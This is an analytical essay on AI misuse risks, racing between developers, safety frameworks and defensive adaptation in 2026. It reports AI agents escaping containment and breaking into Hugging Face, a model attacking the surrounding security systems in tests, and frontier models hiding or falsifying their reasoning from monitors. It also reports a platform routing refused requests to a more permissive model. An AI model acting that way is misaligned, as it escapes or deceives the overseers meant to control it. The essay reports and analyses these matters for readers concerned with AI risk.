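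In another case, up to eight AI agents spent four days in July 2026 attacking Taiwan's government. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents, so AI's role is fairly well established. The security firm that analysed the attack could not tell which model the agents used. The agents' supporting software was open source, but the model could have been closed.

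Open-weight models do remove one obstacle for attackers, the refusal of hacking requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. In those tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, so an attacker using it would not have needed to pose as a security firm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the tasks that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

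### The October 2026 vulnerabilities

In October 2026, so many critical software flaws became public so quickly that people called the month "Black October". The most serious were two flaws in the programming language PHP, together known as PHP2Shell. Around 70% of websites use PHP, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) reports that, under certain conditions, the flaws let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

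A security audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. In 2026, two security teams worked out how, each using a closed model. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) identifies the teams as Calif, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, which used Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

AI's role in the discovery is therefore fairly well established. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The claim flatters OpenAI, whose own programme supported Calif. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. The attackers may have used AI, an early leak or their own skill.

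Attackers used the flaws against real systems, though some sceptics thought the alarm was exaggerated because AI models often write "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions. *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks on a major security company's products. But Whittaker judged at the end of October that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell patch.

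AI's role in the rest of the wave is harder to establish. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) covers a flaw that had been in GitLab, a tool for managing code, for 12 years and has the highest possible severity score. It surfaced in the same month, but that doesn't show that AI found it.

### Evidence that the danger was overstated

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed whether Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model was a real leap in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model to find such flaws, and older models might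 have found many of them with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview, yet its public launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of the Mythos Preview scores came from an early, weaker version. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5, so its uneventful launch is reassuring about closed models with such safeguards, but much less so about a similar model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

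GLM-5.3 is a better test, because it can build exploits and anyone can download it. A few weeks before the October wave, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued that GLM-5.3 had caused little visible harm in its first month. He concluded from this that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April.

On 30 October, Lambert reconsidered. He still largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a new period of instability, but still thought some prominent people had wrongly predicted disaster. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a working exploit for the Firefox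 browser does nothing until someone visits the attacker's website.

That seems a reasonable amount to update. Security researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models, so the events of October provide little direct evidence about open-weight models. But they show that widely used software contained more exploitable flaws than its maintainers had thought, which makes any freely available model that can exploit them more dangerous. A month without visible disaster is also weak evidence, because intruders can stay hidden for much longer. A fairer test would set a period and a measure in advance, such as the number of days that hospitals lose to cyberattacks in the year after GLM-5.3's release.

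Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital.

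### When spread favours attackers

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that giving attackers and defenders the same tools often gives one side an advantage. As both sides get better at finding software flaws, attackers tend to benefit first and defenders later.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, independently. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and the chance of having at least one is:

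1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^20

| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have poor tools | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Both improve | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| Both find half the flaws | 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| Both have very good tools | 95% | 95% | 62% |
| Both have nearly perfect tools | 99% | 99% | 18% |
| The defender has better tools | 50% | 95% | 40% |
| The defender is slow to install fixes | 99% | 80% | 99% |

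When both sides have poor tools, attackers rarely find anything. Attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws, because they then find many that the defender has missed. Once the defender finds nearly every flaw, little is left to exploit.

The last row is most worrying for hospitals, small firms and local governments. They depend on other people to write the fixes and may be slow to install them, so better tools for finding flaws don't help them much. A browser or cloud service whose maker can update every copy quickly is in a much better position.

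In practice, attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unlikely to be independent. Calif and Wiz used different models and found the same two PHP flaws. This overlap helps defenders, because fixing what their model finds also removes much of what an attacker's model would find. It also means a defender who finds a serious flaw should assume someone else will find it soon.

AI can help attackers by making attacks cheaper, even if nobody's skills improve. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 in labour and has a 5% chance of earning $10,000. The expected income is $500, so the attack isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if AI cuts the cost to $50. Anthropic expects lower costs to attract attackers to targets that used to be too small to bother with.

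### Biological misuse

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks in that a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. But biological attackers have to do physical work that a model cannot do for them.

Two experiments published in 2026 give very different impressions of how much AI models help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people without specialist training answered difficult biology questions at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet.

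Those percentages represent only about four and five people, so the laboratory trial cannot rule out a real benefit. Its pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Together, the two results suggest that models in 2025 helped novices much more with knowledge than with laboratory skill. Today's models are considerably better, so the laboratory result may be out of date.

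Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help experts with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this of its current models. The cases it has published of possible biological misuse involve working scientists, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, researchers wanted help with a proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The developer of the AI platform they used arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

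### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the worst case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which humanity has become good at but cannot undo. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve its worst problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something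 at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

AI could help a small group cause mass destruction, for instance by helping it make a pathogen. Bostrom illustrates this danger by asking what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. If a million people could do it and only one in 100,000 wanted to, there would be ten bombers. States might also acquire a weapon that makes striking first look safe, and AI could contribute to this danger by giving one state a decisive military advantage.

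Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to have shown that it contains one. No recorded misuse of AI has so far come close to his threshold. The criminals in Anthropic's cases wanted money, and most of them would have gained nothing from ruining the economy.

The urn comparison also leaves out defence. Whether a technology is a black ball depends on what else exists when it arrives, and the same AI that finds a flaw can help fix it. This objection is strong for software that its makers can update quickly, but weaker for biology, where a defence might arrive only after an epidemic has spread.

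Many people object most strongly to the remedy. To guard against small groups, Bostrom considers policing that could stop almost anyone before they act, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. To guard against states, he considers much stronger global government. He accepts that both could lead to tyranny, and presents them as what safety might require if the hypothesis is true. Abuse is a real danger even with today's technology. In Mali, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of the surveillance system that writes an intelligence file on any phone number.

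## Deciding whether one developer should hold back or stay ahead

A developer that believes its next system is dangerous can stop work on it, keep it for internal use, release it to a few customers, or press on to stay ahead of its rivals. Those rivals are probably only weeks or months behind, so the value of each choice depends on what they do next.

### What each choice achieves if rivals continue

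Pausing delays the world's first system of that kind by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a two-week pause delays the first system by two weeks. A one-year pause delays it by only two months, and the rival then has the system for ten months before the cautious developer does. This assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that distils the leader's models would slow down as well, so a pause can delay the first system for longer than it would if the rival did its own research.

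If the developer finishes the system but keeps it internal, criminals can't sign up to use it and rivals can't distil it. But thieves can still steal it, and it can still misbehave. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The developer can also use the system to speed up its own research, so its lead may grow without outsiders noticing.

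A limited release gives selected defenders a head start and brings in some money. OpenAI chose this course for the most advanced hacking abilities of its model Astra. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get them first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. But access can leak through each added organisation, as it did through the contractors who used Mythos Preview.

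A developer that stays ahead keeps its income, its researchers and its influence over future rules. The usual argument for staying ahead is that someone will build the system anyway, and that this developer would be more careful than the others. Several developers can believe that about themselves at once, which gives each a reason to hurry.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens when teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Their model has five quantities:

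- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters. When it is large, skill decides the race. When it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which is how much a team minds if another team succeeds.

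Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

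Take two teams that know each other's capability. Team A has 0.9 and team B has 0.6, so A leads by 0.3. B can overtake only by cutting its precautions more than 0.3 below A's. If A's precautions are *s*, overtaking is worth just under *s* − 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = 0.3 / *e*

If A is any more careful than this, B gains by overtaking, so A goes no further. With an enmity of 1, A chooses precautions of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, A can take precautions of 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. Doubling A's lead to 0.6 while leaving enmity at 1 would have the same effect.

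Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same precautions:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams make this race more dangerous. Skimping a little on safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team suffers from its own skimping only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

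The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give for different settings.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
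| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team sets its precautions for an average race, while a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skimp on precautions to stay ahead. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other settings. Adding teams can even lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

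Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. They also recommend steering research towards methods that give little reward for taking risks.

Nobody knows the real values of µ or *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also ends when the first AI appears, but in reality the losing teams keep building theirs. It assigns each team's capability at random and has each team choose its precautions once, whereas real companies can react to an accident or make a deal partway through.

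Role-playing games allow for some of this. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI that they and others ran over four years. They found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

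These observations come from facilitators who helped write the game's rules, so they are weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail. They do support one criticism of the mathematical model, that competitors can bargain their way out of a race.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules about the safeguards they need before they train or release more capable models. Anthropic published the first in 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

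In February 2026, Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once a model can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security of roughly SL4. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones, which it designed for weaker attackers.

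Anthropic also made some commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
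- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the behaviour of team A in the race model, which takes extra care only as far as its lead allows. The list omits the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. Roughly, the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking would not trigger the first two commitments.

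The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

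OpenAI's clause therefore sets a minimum level of safeguards, although a low one if the rival has almost none. Anthropic's sets no minimum relative to a careless competitor, but it is the only one of the three that specifies when good behaviour by others would require the company to wait. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's defence is that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

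A developer deciding whether to pause should compare how much the pause would lower its own risk of causing a disaster with how much losing its lead would raise the other developer's risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers will each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If a pause let the first developer halve its risk to 5%, and the second developer's risk stayed at 10%, the total would fall to 14.5%. The pause would do harm overall only if the first developer's loss of the lead raised the second developer's risk above about 14.7%.

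The rival's risk could rise for the reasons Anthropic gives, or because the paused company no longer helps others defend themselves. It could also fall, because a rival with nobody close behind has less need to hurry. In the race model, removing one of five equal teams lowers the risk from 80% to 75% when enmity and µ are 1 and no team knows any team's capability. But the model treats all teams as equally responsible, and Anthropic worries that the responsible one would be the one to leave.

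The effect of a pause also depends on who would take the lead. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If Anthropic paused for a month or two, the lead would most likely pass to a company with nearly the same grade. The companies that failed would benefit most from a pause long enough for them to catch up. The defence of staying ahead is therefore much stronger against a pause of a year than against one of a few weeks.

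Critics object that any company can use the same excuse. If each developer's safeguards depend on everyone else's, careless developers have as much reason to stay careless as careful ones have to stay careful. Each company also judges for itself what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which of its scenarios applies. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking its promise later.

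The old promise was never fully binding, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy and has revised it eight times since 2023. But a public promise is still embarrassing to back down from. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, so Anthropic's retreat also gives them a precedent for doing the same. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had already weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful.

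### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for safety reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

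For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to better isolate its research computers and monitor more of what its models did. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. If the new monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

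No rival joined in. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet in June Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The two positions are consistent if one thinks only a joint pause works.

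OpenAI paused to repair its containment after its own agents had escaped, a purpose that did not depend on rivals. Afterwards, it tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's behaviour, so the pause may have contributed little to it, though it more clearly led to better isolation and monitoring.

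OpenAI does not seem to have lost its technical position because of the pause. By October, GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's hardest cyber range, which none of the other tested companies' models had managed. But the pause lasted only two weeks, which is short compared with most measured leads, so it is weak evidence of how much ground a developer would lose in six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the delay to affect later releases more than the next one.

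OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. It earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The pause was expensive, which makes it look more sincere. But the article also cites a suspicion that a company could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run. Outsiders cannot easily tell the difference, so rivals have less reason to respond with a pause of their own.

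Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. A company that competes for scarce researchers may therefore lose less by pausing than the race model implies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because someone makes them.

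According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by The Verge, OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its top models from 20 September, after one escaped its isolation and reached the internet.

### The argument for getting there first

Some people think the leader should hurry because a large enough lead could let it end the race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that its holder could dominate the world completely. Whether the leader gets one depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

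If, as Yudkowsky argues, someone must perform a "pivotal act", then the leading developer has a duty as well as an opportunity to end the race. On this view, a developer that holds back gives up the only position from which anyone could make the world safe.

The measured leads are too short for this plan to look promising. Within a few months, the leader would have to build the system, establish that it is safe, and use it to stop every other project in the world. The leader would have to trust the system with that task after having little time to test it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from 1945 to 1949, and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

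AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead worth more. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its models double its rate of progress, and the follower gets the same boost on reaching the same point four months later. By then the leader has made eight months' worth of ordinary progress. Its advantage in ability has doubled, but the follower is still only four months behind. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would need its progress to keep accelerating, or a boost that the follower couldn't get, perhaps for lack of chips. That possibility is the best reason to take Bostrom's scenario seriously despite the short leads so far.

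A developer that could stop everyone else would also hold power that no voter or government had given it. Even a well-meaning company might misuse that power, and a later owner or chief executive might not mean well. Anthropic recognises a version of this danger and recommends that developers restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with models that can automate AI research.

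Announcing a plan to pursue a decisive advantage would give rivals a reason to speed up or to sabotage the leader, which could make the race more dangerous long before anyone won it. Losing is tolerable if the winner will share the benefits, but it may seem as bad as a disaster if the winner intends to dominate. In the race model, this is a rise in enmity. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 in the two-team example increased the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, with no change in either team's ability.

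A more modest argument for staying ahead, close to Christiano's, is that the leader can use a few months' advantage for safety research and defence without trying to stop anyone else. This needs only a short lead and is much less threatening to others. The argument holds only if the leader does the defensive work and slows down when its own system isn't safe, so it doesn't justify a company staying ahead mainly to sell more.

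### The staff debates of November 2026

Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, Mills reported that by late November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. One concern was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

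Staff also discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use. Companies could still sell products that the models helped create, for example in science or mathematics, without giving customers the models themselves. That would prevent most misuse by customers and make distillation much harder, but it would not address loss of control, which was these employees' original concern. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use would also leave a few companies as the only users of the world's most powerful technology, and outsiders would know even less about it.

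Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. But some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

Two nearly equal companies that each know the other has a dangerous unreleased AI model are close to the worst case in the race model. Neither can be much more careful than the other without risking falling behind. Many people at AI companies see the same problem. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories argue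 that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each time a developer reached an agreed threshold, it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity scores, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

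In the race model, teams that can see how close their rivals are may take more risks, which is a reason for some caution about publishing those scores before there is an agreement. If companies agreed to stop at each threshold, the scores would help them check on one another. Perplexity would also miss some dangers, because later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using other tests as well, but hasn't yet specified where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass.

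## Using the lead time to strengthen defences

Even if no developer holds back, a dangerous capability takes some months to spread from its first holder to everyone else, and defenders can use those months. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when attackers can do it.

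Toner argues that trying to stop the spread permanently would fail, because the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few developers with the largest data centres, but to keep novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

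She does favour some delay, since holding back public releases lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start before any model has the ability. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She suggested measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean anything that reduces the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. A society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or remedy the damage. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, that could mean banning the attacker's AI account, fixing the software the attacker would break into, or restoring patient records from a backup, which helps even if nobody foresaw the attack.

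### Resilience or nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They also object to restricting people who have done no harm because of what others might do.

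A policy that relies on one chokepoint fails completely if someone gets past it, whereas resilience spreads the defence over many places. Suppose one control stops 90% of attackers, while three other defences stop 60% each. If the three are independent, together they stop about 94% (1 − 0.4^3). They would do worse if they all depended on the same flawed software.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs "action and investment by a much wider set of actors" (quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes). This is a serious difficulty when the buffer is short, because thousands of hospitals have to install their own updates, whereas a handful of companies can agree to delay a release.

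Some harms may also leave no time to adapt. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines took almost 11 months to be authorised after scientists published the virus's genome, longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail in hacking. Defences against a new pathogen therefore have to exist beforehand and work against many diseases, as masks and disease monitoring do. Toner concedes that a new technique might suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

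I think delaying AI's spread and strengthening defences can work together against hacking, because a few months' delay can give defenders time to fix many vulnerabilities. The case for delay is stronger for biology, because defences there take longer to improve.

### Detecting the capability and warning people

Someone first has to notice that a model can do something new. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

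On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They admitted that none of their advice to company leaders was new: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, restrict who can log in to what, and rehearse the response to a break-in.

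The joint warning came 76 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build exploits. An organisation that waited for the warning before acting therefore had about two months before the launch. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks for safety checks, which would have added two weeks if the delay came after the launch.

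### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

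By October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic did not say what share the partners had fixed, so outsiders cannot judge the repair work, which is the larger part of the project.

More information is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. The May figures come from Anthropic's first update and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (2026).

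| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. At the average pace between the two dates, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real situation is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic's count misses some fixes, many reports were recent, and maintainers will decide that some flaws don't need fixing.

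Finding flaws has become much easier than checking and repairing them. Outside security firms reproduce many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and a serious flaw then takes two weeks to fix on average. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool fixed over 2,100 flaws using an older Claude model.

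Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, and had reported 1,129 flaws this way by late May. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanning service Anthropic launched in October, which sends such reports to open-source projects that sign up. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do more of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

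### How much the project achieved

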